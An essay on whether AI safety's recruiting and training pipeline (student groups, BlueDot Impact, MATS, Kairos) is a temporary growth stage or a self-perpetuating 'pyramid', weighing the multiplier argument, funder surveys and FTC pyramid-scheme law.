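# Early exponential growth as a defense of recruiter-heavy AI safety pipelines

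## How AI safety recruits people, and what "pyramid" means here

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A conspicuous part of the field is made up of student groups, courses and fellowships that exist to bring in more people. Critics say that those people mostly go on to recruit others, and some critics use the word "pyramid". One defense is that a young field growing exponentially has to build its training programs first, so its large share of recruiters and trainers is temporary. No single text seems to make this defense in full, but funders, program directors and commenters have each made parts of it.

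Today's headcount can't show whether the field is still building its programs or has become good only at recruiting. In either case, one person in three might work on recruiting and training (the figure is invented). The difference would show over time, because the fraction would fall as graduates moved into other work in the first case but not in the second. People in effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with one's money and career, had the same debate about their movement a decade ago, and many people came to AI safety through it. In the comments on Ben Todd's *Why we need more meta* (2015), one person proposed comparing the split between the two kinds of work in 2014 with the split in 2015. Another warned that everything was growing so fast that slightly old figures could put an estimate off by a factor of two.

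### Direct work and field-building

Direct work is research, policy, engineering or communication meant to reduce AI risk itself. Testing whether a model will deceive its operators is direct work, and so is drafting a law that requires such tests. Field-building is recruiting, training, connecting and supporting the people who will do direct work. An organizer is a person whose main job is field-building, such as someone who runs a course, a fellowship or a student group. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety, prefers the term "capacity-building" to "field-building". Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, a member of the team.

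The line between field-building and direct work is blurrier than the definitions suggest. 80,000 Hours counts grantmakers, podcasts and the scenario *AI 2027* as field-building, the last two because they are often someone's first contact with the subject. But *AI 2027* could just as well be counted as direct work, since it can be seen as communication that tries to reduce the risk. A professor may spend most of her time on research and still train dozens of students. Any estimate of the share of organizers in a field depends on many such classifications. In the 2015 thread, a commenter added up budgets and got $4.2 million for movement-building and similar work against $52 million for direct charities. After setting aside the disputed cases and adding some grants that the first count had missed, the same person got $3.2 million against $62 million. The recount alone lowered the share from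 between 7 and 8 percent to about 5.

Field-builders justify their work with the multiplier argument. In Bergal's version, if you spend a little time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of her life, instead of spending that time on direct work yourself, you nearly double what you achieve in your lifetime. She adds that this depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade equally talented people. *Now What*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" (EA stands for effective altruism). The essay accepts the reasoning for one person but points out that if everyone followed it, nobody would do the direct work.

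### From a student group to a job

A second-year computer science student who knows nobody in the field might see a flyer for her university's AI safety group and join its reading program, which runs for about seven weeks, often with dinner. She pays nothing. Other students run the group, and the money for the food may well come from Pathfinder, a program for student organizers. According to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, a group gets $500 at first and later a budget that its organizers draft with a mentor's help, and some graduate students also get a stipend for their time. Pathfinder is run by Kairos, which started in 2024 and announced in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. The program has grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100.

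This first step seems to matter a lot. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or looked likely to, and asked what had shaped their careers. A quarter of them put a university group among their top four influences, more than named any other influence. Bergal acknowledges that the sample is weak. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organizations, and respondents may have been more likely to think of programs that Coefficient Giving funds because Coefficient Giving ran the survey.

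If the student likes what she reads, her next stop is probably BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that over 10,000 people have taken its courses and that it has a staff of 20. The courses are free and online. According to BlueDot Impact, she can read for two or three hours each week and then join a two-hour live discussion with about eight peers and a facilitator, or finish a whole course in under a week. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the course for people with a research background, takes 30 hours. Donors pay for all of this. BlueDot has raised $71 million, and Bergal lists it among Coefficient Giving's biggest grantees. BlueDot has also given $12.6 million to people who are changing careers or starting projects.

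After the course she needs research experience, which she gets through a fellowship, where newcomers do supervised work for weeks or months, usually with a stipend. Places are scarcer than on the course. SPAR, a remote program that pairs beginners with mentors, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, and Kairos, which runs it, expected to accept well over 500 people. The best-known fellowship is MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students. In the cohort that starts in January 2027, she would spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London under a mentor from an organization such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the nonprofit Redwood Research. MATS would pay her $6,400 a month, cover her housing, meals and travel, and provide up to $16,000 a month for computing if she is on a technical track. Coefficient Giving is a major funder here too.

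The next step is a job, and by MATS's own count about 80 percent of former fellows work in AI safety or security. Typical employers are the safety teams at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as Redwood and METR, which tests what AI models can do. The source of funding may change at this step. Anthropic pays its own researchers and the British government funds its institute, but nonprofits usually depend on donors, often the same ones who paid for the earlier steps. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organization Apollo Research after going through MATS, told Bergal that Apollo's starting capital came from AI safety philanthropy.

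But the job may also be organizing. Two of the careers Bergal describes are similar until the last step. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group, met Redwood's chief executive at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as a member of its technical staff. Ryan Kidd helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland, took an early introductory course and went through the MATS pilot. He then sent one of the program's organizers a document on how he would improve it, and has co-led MATS since late 2022. Bergal acknowledges that she hand-picked her examples, so they show that both routes exist but not how many people take each.

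Organizers now have more training and jobs open to them. MATS opened a Founding and Field-Building track in autumn 2026. Kairos grew from three people in January 2026 to 12 within the year and has advertised program manager posts at $140,000 to $195,000, with higher pay in San Francisco. A critic would see a closed loop here, because our student can end up earning a good salary by helping other students start groups like the one she joined. Organizers mostly complain of the opposite problem, that too few people go into this work. 80,000 Hours reports that most people who go through Pathfinder, a program for student organizers, have so far gone into research. It also cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, that about 2,000 people will train as research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 as fellows of any other kind.

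### Promoting a line of work and promoting the movement

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "meta" for two activities. In effective altruism, the word meant work one step removed from helping anybody. Peter Wildeford (then writing as Peter Hurford, the name later authors cite) worried in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it* (2015) that the movement might become good at expanding itself and at little else. Todd replied that most of what people called meta either compared causes or promoted something definite, such as a particular charity. He thought Wildeford was mainly worried about "second level" meta, which promotes effective altruism in the abstract and hopes that the people who join will do good projects later. Todd could find only one full-time organization doing that, plus some volunteers and a few projects such as a book. Rohin Shah's *Thoughts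 on the "Meta Trap"* (2016) added to Wildeford's list of worries and used "meta" in roughly this narrower sense.

By Todd's definition, AI safety is itself a definite cause, so all recruiting for it would count as the first, less worrying kind. To be useful within AI safety, the distinction has to separate promoting a particular research agenda from promoting the field in general. A MATS mentor who takes on a fellow for a particular agenda is promoting that agenda, and after 12 weeks others can check whether the fellow has produced any research. A student group that tells its members that AI risk is urgent and that they should find some way to help is promoting the field in general. It leaves them to choose their work, which can include running the student group.

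Much of the pyramid charge applies only to this general kind of promotion, because a recruit with no particular work in mind can easily assume that recruiting is the work. Many programs combine general appeals with specific problems. BlueDot's technical course surveys open research problems, and BlueDot Impact advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve. This gives students more direction than "come and help", but they still have to find the problem themselves.

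### What makes a business a pyramid scheme

In United States law, a pyramid scheme is an illegal kind of company that sells through a network of participants, each of whom can recruit more participants. Companies that sell this way can also be legal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, oversees them. The FTC staff's non-binding *Business Guidance Concerning Multi-Level Marketing* takes its definition of the illegal kind from a 1975 decision against a company called Koscot Interplanetary. Under the Koscot test, participants pay the company for the right to sell a product and the right to receive rewards for recruiting more participants, where those rewards are "unrelated to the sale of the product to ultimate users". An ultimate user is mainly an outside customer who buys the product because they want it.

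Participants in a pyramid scheme pay to join and get their money back by recruiting others who pay. If each person recruits two, the layers run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and whenever recruiting stops, the last layer holds more than half of all participants. They lose their money however hard they try to recruit, because they have no one beneath them. This is why the Koscot decision called it "inevitably deceptive" to promise that anyone can recoup an investment by getting others to invest.

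A company can be a pyramid scheme even if it sells a real product. BurnLounge sold packages of music merchandise and sales websites, and argued that its participants wanted the merchandise. When a court made it offer the packages separately from the chance to earn money, monthly sales fell by almost 98 percent. FTC staff also think that no percentage of outside sales makes a company safe, and they look instead at the behavior that the whole structure rewards. The industry disputes this. *FTC Staff Doubles Down on Rejected Koscot Standard for Pyramiding Claims*, a commentary from the law firm Kelley Drye, notes that the agency argued for its reading in a case against the company Neora and lost. Companies prefer a test based on whether the rewards come primarily from retail sales.

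AI safety doesn't meet the first element of this definition, because the student in the example never paid anyone. BlueDot taught her for free and MATS covered her rent. The money comes from outside, so she has no payment to recoup from the next recruit. The people who recruited her earn salaries or stipends, but no commission on anyone she later brings in. She can lose time and perhaps a better career elsewhere, which are real losses but different from losing money she paid to join.

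Nobody has to be deceiving her, either, since an organizer who tells a student that the field needs people can believe it and be right. The closest thing to a false promise is described in *Now What*, which complains that people who took BlueDot's course some years ago had come to believe that a few courses in a row would make them AI safety researchers. They then found it very hard to get into MATS or similar programs. The essay blames poor communication between the different stages and says the problem seems to persist.

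So the charge is about structure, and a critic can make it without accusing anyone of fraud. Direct work replaces sales to outside customers as the purpose of recruiting, and the FTC staff's question about what a structure rewards still applies. Here the rewards are mostly grants, which funders judge partly by career changes. Bergal's team, for example, ran its surveys partly to evaluate its own grants. When Kairos announced its $50 million, it cited about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs. If those jobs are in research and policy, the number is roughly comparable to a count of sales to outside customers. But Kairos counts any job at a "mission-aligned organization in AI safety or policy", which could presumably include another field-building organization. To the extent that some of the 80 went to one, the grant rewards recruiting recruiters.

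## The argument that a large organizer share is a temporary stage

A field can't train anyone until somebody has built a training program. Its first members may therefore do more good by teaching others than by doing direct work themselves, and for some years the field will seem to do little except recruit. Several people have supplied pieces of this defense, and together the pieces make an argument with four steps:

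1. Training has to exist before trained people do. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, calls training programs and founders the "primary constraints" on the field's growth.
2. Early organizers multiply, because each can bring several people into direct work. Bergal, Kidd and 80,000 Hours all assert this.
3. The jobs will follow as the field grows. MATS gave this answer to its critics in 2023, and a commenter on Bergal's post gave a newer version of it in 2026.
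4. Organizers will then make up a smaller share of the field. Defenders mostly take this for granted, and none of them seems to have argued for it at length.

The last step of the argument is the claim that the organizer share will eventually fall. Without it, the other steps could justify a large share forever, and it doesn't follow from them. If organizers and direct workers both double every three years, the share stays the same. The defense also needs a reason to expect training programs to grow more slowly than the field they supply.

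### Training programs as the bottleneck

Kidd would like the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would take growth of 33 to 78 percent a year. He estimates that the number of working researchers grows by about 25 percent a year, which would make the field only six times larger in that time. Applications to MATS have been growing faster than the number of researchers. He concludes that the field lacks people who can start organizations and run training programs.

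He blames incentives for this. Researchers tend to get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisors, so an ambitious newcomer becomes a researcher even if she would have been better at starting something. He also thinks that funders held young organizations back. An influential 2022 memo warned that mass recruiting would dilute the field, while AI companies went on to double or triple each year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

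Kidd describes the post as "hot takes" with less substantiation than he would like, credits ChatGPT as a coauthor, and says he has an obvious conflict of interest because he runs a field-building organization.

The number of applicants may be growing faster than the number of working researchers because there are too few training places, but a shortage of jobs could also explain Kidd's figures. In that case, more training would only add to the number of people waiting for jobs. One commenter objected that employers like Anthropic and Google DeepMind can hire many people, so anyone who merely wants a bigger field should work there, though the commenter thought the consequences would often be bad. Kidd answered that a great founder would do more by starting a new research organization or training program. His case for founders covers both, but they have opposite effects on the organizer share.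 A new research organization lowers the share by creating direct jobs, while a new training program raises it, at least until its graduates find work.

### The multiplier argument

The multiplier argument is meant to show why an early organizer can be worth more than an early researcher. It has two premises. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal defends only one of them at length, that talented people can be persuaded to join. The other concerns the value of the direct work you would give up. She says she has no rigorous method of comparison for this, and offers her intuitions and those of people she trusts.

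She still thinks that many of the marginal hires at Apollo, Redwood, METR, Anthropic's safety teams and similar employers could found a field-building organization or join one early, and that they would do more good there. She applied the same reasoning to her own career. In 2021 she split her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity-building, and she later moved to capacity-building full time because she judged that team to be several times, perhaps ten times, more impactful. She thinks the opportunities in technical research have improved a lot since then.

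Bergal asked four people outside capacity-building for their views. Two work at Coefficient Giving and warmly agreed with her. The other two help lead Redwood, and their answers are more useful because they added qualifications. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, thought field-building was underrated but wanted people in direct work to spend more of their time on it. That way, the field could train more people without adding full-time organizers. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive, didn't know how many of those marginal hires could found anything.

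Shlegeris also compared his organization, Redwood, with Kidd's, MATS. He saw them as two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done, and found it very unclear which was better. He thought MATS looked "at the very least competitive", and that any rule of thumb that would have told people not to work there early on had proved wrong. This is about as close as anyone comes to comparing training with research over the same years. The concession carries some weight because Shlegeris heads a research organization, although Redwood also benefits from MATS, through which it found Adam Kaufman. But he was giving an impression, not counting papers or people. He was also describing one of the most successful programs in the field, so his comparison doesn't cover field-building that failed, such as a student group that folded after a year.

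80,000 Hours estimates the multiplier for BlueDot, which has a team of seven. By its count, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10 percent more likely to join the field, they would have added nearly 100 careers. But the 10 percent is an assumption. At 1 percent, the team would have added about ten careers, not much more than the seven its members could have supplied by doing direct work. The figure of 1,000 is also odd, because 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at "over a thousand" people in 2025. Unless the field has grown very fast since then, the two counts must use different definitions of an AI safety role.

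Critics of Kidd's post doubted that recruits' work is as good as the work their recruiters gave up. One wrote that multiplier effects are "difficult to get and easy to overestimate", because people drift from the important problem to an easier one that doesn't matter. Another claimed that half of recent MATS fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, and replied that MATS had accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings of fellows had risen. The critic answered that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people applied for the wrong reasons, and that newer mentors might be rating fellows mainly on machine-learning skill. Both may be right, since Kidd was measuring technical ability and the critic cared more about whether fellows understood the danger.

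Capacity-building can also multiply harm. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if they count, the record of capacity-building so far is probably negative. Bergal replied that the record would then also have to include the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risk, and she thinks the world would be worse off without that movement. She added that AI already attracts so much money and talent that new recruits can't speed it up much.

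### What the surveys measured

Bergal's main evidence that persuasion works comes from her team's 2020 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, 60 percent of the 329 respondents named a program or organization that her team was funding among their top four influences. After university groups, the most common answers were 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and effective altruism conferences (12 percent), while 11 percent named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Only six people named MATS, but Bergal warns that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. The survey is therefore much better evidence for the student groups and career advice of that period than for the fellowships the field now relies on.

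The 2020 survey is the better documented of the two. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then known, and its advisors picked 242 people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. They offered each person $200, and 217 replied. As a rough bar, advisors had to be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person in the field. Some advisors worked at organizations that the survey asked about. Because nearly 90 percent of those invited replied, the results depend far more on who was invited than on who declined.

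Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, acknowledges that the results are "primarily data about success stories", with very little about people who set out toward this work and then left. A student who joined a reading group, spent a year applying for jobs and went back to software engineering had almost no chance of being invited to take the survey, so the percentages would look the same even if there were a hundred such students for every person who succeeded.

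Respondents also knew that a funder was running the survey, and some presumably hoped for its money. 80,000 Hours, a grantee and one of the influences respondents named, cites the survey under the heading "Fieldbuilding works" and describes the respondents as several hundred people in the field. But some had only seemed likely to join the field, and the survey covered work on global catastrophic risks in general.

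Even an honest and accurate answer measures influence on a career, which is different from the value of the work done in it. In 2020 the team tried to account for this by weighting each respondent, so that one person with a weight of 20 counted as much as two with a weight of 10. But the weights were the advisors' guesses about how much good each career would eventually do, and Open Philanthropy stressed how uncertain they were.

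An influence can also bring someone into the field sooner when they would have entered it anyway. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a grant and a fellowship had made him useful much sooner, but that he would probably have found his way into the work without them. His colleague Catherine Brewer guessed that the AI safety crowd at Oxford had sped things up by perhaps six months, though this also led to a summer fellowship. In Bergal's multiplier example, the recruiter gets credit for a friend's entire career. If the friend would have arrived six months later anyway, the recruiter has gained six months of work. Others described larger effects. Kaufman, for instance, thought that without Harvard's AI safety group he would have been more depressed and confused about what to do.

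For the pyramid charge, the biggest problem is that recruiters count as successes. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to do, and one group was "Meta", which mostly meant growing and improving the movement. The 2023 respondents also included staff at capacity-building organizations. So if a university group inspired a student to spend her career running university groups, she would count toward the 60 percent. She may well go on to recruit good researchers, but we can't tell from the survey whether she does.

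### Whether the jobs will follow

Persuading people to join achieves little if nobody can employ them. By 2023 critics complained that programs like MATS produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs or training places. Kidd, replying for MATS, said that graduates were creating jobs themselves. Three alumni had started teams or organizations that hired others: a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Leap Labs and Apollo Research. He also expected rising interest in AI to bring in more employers and funders.

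One fellow who founds an organization can create jobs for many others, and Apollo is a good example. Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop a research agenda and met some of his first colleagues. By 2026 Apollo was on Bergal's list of larger organizations whose marginal hires might do better in field-building. But Kidd could name only three founders, and the critics were worried about the graduates who didn't start organizations and had nowhere to work.

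He also counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes, as long as they did more work relevant to alignment or gained skills that might later get them hired. This part of his answer is hard to test because nearly any graduate could meet that standard. MATS could therefore meet its own goals even if its graduates didn't get jobs in the field.

By 2026, hopes for future jobs depended partly on Anthropic. The commenter on Bergal's post expected Anthropic donors to give far more to AI safety very soon, and growing public awareness to bring in still more money. The commenter argued that the field would then lack enough good people to fund, and that training programs should start now because they take time to produce results. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible, but far from guaranteed, that an Anthropic stock-market listing would lead to such an increase in donations.

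This is more specific than Kidd's forecast because it includes a source for the money. But the money wouldn't necessarily go to direct work. Kairos gave "a higher availability of funding" as one of its reasons for expanding in 2026, so more money can also lead to more organizers.

### What would make the share fall

Ben Todd came closest to saying how much field-building is enough. Replying in 2015 to Wildeford's warning about a meta trap, he wrote that everyone already agreed the effective altruism movement shouldn't be all meta, and that the returns to meta work would eventually diminish. He asked how much the movement was spending on meta and how much it should spend. He estimated that the current share was less than 5 percent of the movement's resources and guessed that the best share was 10 to 20 percent. Wildeford aimed to give half of his own donations to meta projects as an example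 for the movement. By Todd's figures, the movement would have had to increase its meta share tenfold to match him. Todd was therefore less enthusiastic about meta than Wildeford, but he still thought the movement needed much more of it.

The commenter who counted the budgets again also got about 5 percent. But these are shares of money, so they don't correspond closely to an organizer share, which is a share of people. They also depend heavily on GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In the first count, GiveWell accounted for half of the meta budget, and Todd's figure for the rest of the movement relied on about $40 million that donors had given on its recommendations. The same commenter found in a 2014 survey of self-identified effective altruists that 20 percent of their donations, by number, went to organizations on the meta list. Someone replied that the survey probably overrepresented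 people who like meta. Even if it did, when the question is who works in a field, its most committed members seem a better comparison than everyone who follows a charity evaluator's advice.

Todd argued for a rise, but his range has an upper limit. Another commenter in the thread worried about organizations that keep adding jobs without setting credible limits in advance. Someone defending the hiring answered that GiveWell aimed to keep its budget at 10 percent of the money it moved. A rule like that would cap the share automatically, but Bergal, Kidd and 80,000 Hours don't propose one for AI safety. All three want people who would otherwise do research or policy work to move into field-building, which would raise the share before it could fall.

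The organizer share might fall later if programs could take on more participants without hiring many more staff. Kairos offers some evidence that they can. With a very small staff, it expanded Pathfinder and made SPAR five times larger, and it credits its early focus on programs with low costs per participant. But its leaders later decided that participants needed more support than such a small staff could give them. They are now hiring dedicated teams for each program, aim to employ 18 people by the end of 2026, and think SPAR should stop trying so hard to keep its variable costs low.

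Training time can't justify a large organizer share for long either. Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now start having an impact within about five to nine months, down from the one to three years it used to expect. Slower participants will take longer. But if a good recruit can be useful within a year, a program that opened in 2021 should have been sending people into direct work for several years already. To justify keeping as many organizers as before, the defense has to rely on the field continuing to grow.

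### A shortage of organizers

Defenders' best rebuttal of the pyramid charge is their report that recruiters are scarce. If AI safety mainly turned recruits into recruiters, they should be easy to find. 80,000 Hours talked to leaders across the field, who broadly agreed that field-building is some of the most valuable work in AI safety and that good field-builders are very hard to hire. While the think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, only a few qualified people applied to help run it. Bergal says she wrote her post partly because she and her colleagues at Coefficient Giving are so much more excited about this work than the people who could be doing it.

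People join a pyramid scheme to profit from recruiting, but in AI safety, pay and prestige mostly favor research. 80,000 Hours warns prospective field-builders that the median technical role pays more, that field-building has a less clear career path, and that moving from field-building into direct work is generally harder than moving the other way. Someone who takes an organizing job anyway probably isn't doing it because it offers the best rewards. These disadvantages are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the pyramid charge, in which recruiting is each recruit's natural next step.

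But whether organizers are scarce depends on how many of them funders want. If funders create organizing jobs faster than people apply for them, the field can have plenty of vacancies while the organizer share rises. The people reporting the shortage also have an interest in it. Bergal funds field-building, Kidd runs a training program, and MATS and 80,000 Hours are among the biggest grantees of Bergal's team. Their reports aren't fully independent either, since Bergal commented on drafts of the 80,000 Hours guide, which quotes her view on marginal hires approvingly. Employers can be trusted when they report that hardly anyone applied for a job, but these sources are less reliable on whether the field needed that job.

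The field has responded to the shortage by training more organizers. In April 2026 Kairos argued that the research pipeline had matured enormously and that the biggest gap was now in generalists, people who can run projects and organizations. It launched the Generator Residency with Constellation to train them. According to *what 27 ai safety generalists are building this summer*, some members of the first cohort serve as chiefs of staff or build research tools, while others support university groups or run workshops for newcomers. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, for example, run a free three-day program for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. If enough residents stay in this kind of work, the shortage will ease, and the defenders will no longer be able to cite it as their best evidence against the pyramid charge.

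## The argument that recruiting perpetuates itself

The worry that recruiting can become its own purpose is older than BlueDot, MATS or Kairos. As a student, Peter Wildeford joked about a "Club Club" that would spend every meeting on advertising itself, recruiting and keeping its members. When he wrote about the meta trap in 2015, he admitted that on grumpy days he feared effective altruism might become that club. He didn't think it had yet, and he funded recruiting projects himself, but he thought a movement could get there through a series of decisions that each looked sensible.

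### Wildeford's chain of steps

His main example was a plan to pay someone to find volunteer mentors. The mentors would advise new student groups, the groups would recruit students, and the students would graduate and give part of their salaries to effective charities. Wildeford had funded a version of this plan. Each step multiplies the possible payoff but adds a way to fail. For instance, the mentors might be worse than the paid employee would have been, or the groups might never persuade anyone to donate.

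Wildeford compared the appeal of such plans to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than one part of it. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80% chance of working (an invented figure), the whole plan has about a one in three chance. To be a better bet than a donation that was certain to work, it would have to do more than three times as much good when it succeeded. Wildeford accepted that many plans might do so, and asked only that people examine a plan more carefully the further it is from helping anyone.

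Changing the last step turns this into Club Club. If the groups tell students that starting more groups is the best thing they can do, every step can succeed without any donation reaching a charity.

Wildeford had three other warnings. Giving to "meta" as if it were a cause lets donors avoid deciding which problem matters most. People who keep building capacity may never start the direct work, especially if they don't know how much time they have. And good direct work can attract people better than recruiters do. GiveWell did little marketing, but its research still attracted many donors, including a big foundation.

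Stefan Schubert disagreed in the comments. He thought people were naturally biased towards direct work because its effects are easier to see. He pointed out that most people once produced food, whereas many now work on improving how others produce things, and that this change accompanied enormous progress. He accepted that a movement has to stop growing at some point, but wrote that the question was what to prioritize now, and he gave a lot of weight to recruiting early. Wildeford replied that effective altruists had the opposite bias and were far more excited about meta work than about GiveWell's top charities. Neither had data on this, and Schubert suggested collecting some.

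### Whether a movement can change course

The objection most relevant to the growth defense comes from Jeff Kaufman, whom Wildeford quoted from a talk at an effective altruism conference. Kaufman favored putting substantial effort into growth, but he said it was "not going to work" for a movement to devote itself entirely to growing and then switch to helping people once it was big. He tried to split his own efforts evenly between the two.

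Kaufman gave little argument for this, but he might be right. An organization that has grown by recruiting has hired people who are good at events and persuasion, and its donors expect it to keep recruiting. To change course, it would need different staff and perhaps different donors. 80,000 Hours warns that moving from field-building into direct work is harder than moving the other way, which suggests that individuals have this problem too.

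Kaufman's objection seriously weakens the defense if today's organizers have to become the researchers who do the direct work later. But the organizer share can also fall while every organizer keeps organizing, as long as enough of their graduates do something else. MATS doesn't have to turn into a research organization for this to happen. The objection is more damaging to a student group that teaches its members little except how to run the group, because they have nothing else to move on to.

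### Shah's additions

Rohin Shah was coordinating local effective altruism groups when he extended Wildeford's list in 2016, and he thought most meta charities deserved more money. He wasn't worried about Club Club because he thought every recruiting organization helps some other organization, and the chain eventually reaches somebody doing direct work unless an organization along the way drastically changes direction. He agreed with Wildeford that a long chain has a high risk of achieving nothing, but noted that if a program supports many groups, they are unlikely to all fail.

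Shah also worried that the good done at the end of the chain might be much smaller than anyone thought. Errors compound along the chain. If four successive organizations each overestimate their effect by 50%, the estimate at the top is about five times the true figure. Published figures also tend to be averages, while a donor's next dollar usually pays for the least effective activity. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, claimed to raise $104 for each dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. He wouldn't have been surprised if the next dollar spent raised less than a dollar on the pessimistic assumptions.

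Several organizations can also take credit for the same person. In Shah's invented example, five organizations each spend $1,000 on Alice, who then does $2,000 worth of additional good. Each can correctly say that she wouldn't have done it without its contribution, so each reports a return of two to one, even though together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 worth of good.

AI safety has the same accounting problem. A researcher may have gone through a student group, BlueDot, SPAR and MATS, and all four could count her as a success. This could also happen in Coefficient Giving's survey, so adding up the programs' separate results would count many people more than once.

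Shah's answer to Club Club works only against the extreme case. Suppose three in ten of each year's recruits (again an invented figure) become organizers and the rest do direct work. Recruiting does lead to direct work, as he expected, but the organizer share will settle at around three in ten and stay there however large the field grows. This weaker claim is enough for critics of AI safety, because the defense depends on the share falling.

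### How a pipeline could reproduce itself

No critic seems to have written out how recruiting would perpetuate itself, but scattered complaints suggest the following sequence, in which nobody does anything wrong. A student joins an AI safety group, likes the people who run it and takes over from them when they graduate. She applies for research jobs and doesn't get one, but a training program hires her because she has run a group for two years. The program reports more participants than the year before, and a funder pays for it to expand, which creates more jobs for people like her.

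Imitation is the easiest part of the argument to believe. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a colleague of the writer who had picked up so many of other people's gestures and speech habits that someone could tell who had influenced him. The writer spent a summer in the Generator Residency, and over that summer their own sense of which careers were reasonable changed too. Some students the writer knows treat running their university's AI safety group as a full-time job and do the bare minimum to stay enrolled.

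But these anecdotes don't show that newcomers mainly copy organizers. The residency took place at Constellation, where people from many of the main AI safety organizations work, so a resident could just as well copy a researcher. Student groups have fewer researchers around, but their organizers can introduce members to some. Adam Kaufman thought he probably got his job at Redwood by talking to Buck Shlegeris at a student retreat.

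Of the nine people whose careers appear in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, five had done some organizing. One of them, Gabriel Wu, directed Harvard's AI safety group and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Three others run programs or events or make videos for newcomers. Bergal picked all nine, so the proportions mean little, but Wu's example shows that people who run a group don't always make a career of it.

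There is less evidence that people who fail to become researchers end up in organizing jobs. Ryan Kidd had applied unsuccessfully to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk before he joined the MATS pilot, but he was doing research under a mentor there when MATS invited him to help run the program. Rachel Weinberg, who founded The Curve, a conference for people with opposing views on AI, took a semester off to study AI safety and decided that research didn't interest her. Neither seems to have become an organizer for lack of other options.

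The reported shortage of good organizers also counts against this part of the story, since employers who turn away most applicants aren't offering an easy fallback. One commenter on Bergal's post thought many people avoid field-building because it seems like "not a real career", and suggested that Bergal's team insure them with a stipend for up to five years if their project failed and they couldn't find another decent job. But some positions are less demanding, and a rejected researcher might well start in one of those. Bergal thinks programs and events can do a lot of good without being exceptionally well run, which makes them a good bet for a wider range of people.

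The complaint about numbers has better support. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that programs can easily count applications, completed fellowships and job placements, but have a harder time seeing what happens later. Someone who takes a job, gets a bad manager and leaves after six months still counts as a placement. Another cohort of thirty looks better in an impact report than one person who stayed effective for five years.

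Shah described in 2016 how such counts could distort the work. If a team that supports local groups wants as many large groups as possible, the groups may start counting vaguely interested students as members. If a group wants more pledges to charity, it may lure students with free food and then press them to sign. He didn't believe all of this was happening, but he suspected milder versions were. AI safety programs publish such counts, though nobody seems to have shown that any program recruited worse people to raise its numbers. Shah proposed publishing individual cases so that outsiders could judge what had changed. Bergal did this with her nine cases, but they would be a better check if somebody else had chosen them.

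Bergal's team has 11 people, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking staff, and its job is to increase the number of talented people working on catastrophic risks. If the field ever had enough recruits, the team would have to argue for shrinking itself. Shah noticed a similar bias among founders of recruiting organizations, who tend to be people who already believed in recruiting. Bergal's move to capacity-building suggests that the same selection affects grantmakers.

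Still, two thirds of those grantmakers work on something else. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd complains that training programs "arrived late relative to need" and still have lower status than the research organizations they helped build. If funders had always rewarded growth for its own sake, we would expect the programs to have arrived early. His complaint fits the caution of 2022 better than 2026, when Kairos got its $50 million. Funders are clearly paying for growth now, but they would also do so if the growth defense were right.

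### Student groups in a field with few jobs

In the early 2020s, when many university effective altruism groups were considering a switch to AI safety, a post on the movement's forum argued that a student community was the wrong model for the field. The writer estimated that under 1 percent of members would get jobs in AI safety, which would make such a community hard to sustain and waste a lot of its organizers' time. The writer wanted organizers to leave their groups and build a pipeline aimed specifically at jobs, which would probably employ fewer organizers. The writer allowed that alignment might be valuable enough to justify 10 or even 100 recruiters for each engineering vacancy, but didn't see why the field would need them if the main problem was that applicants weren't qualified.

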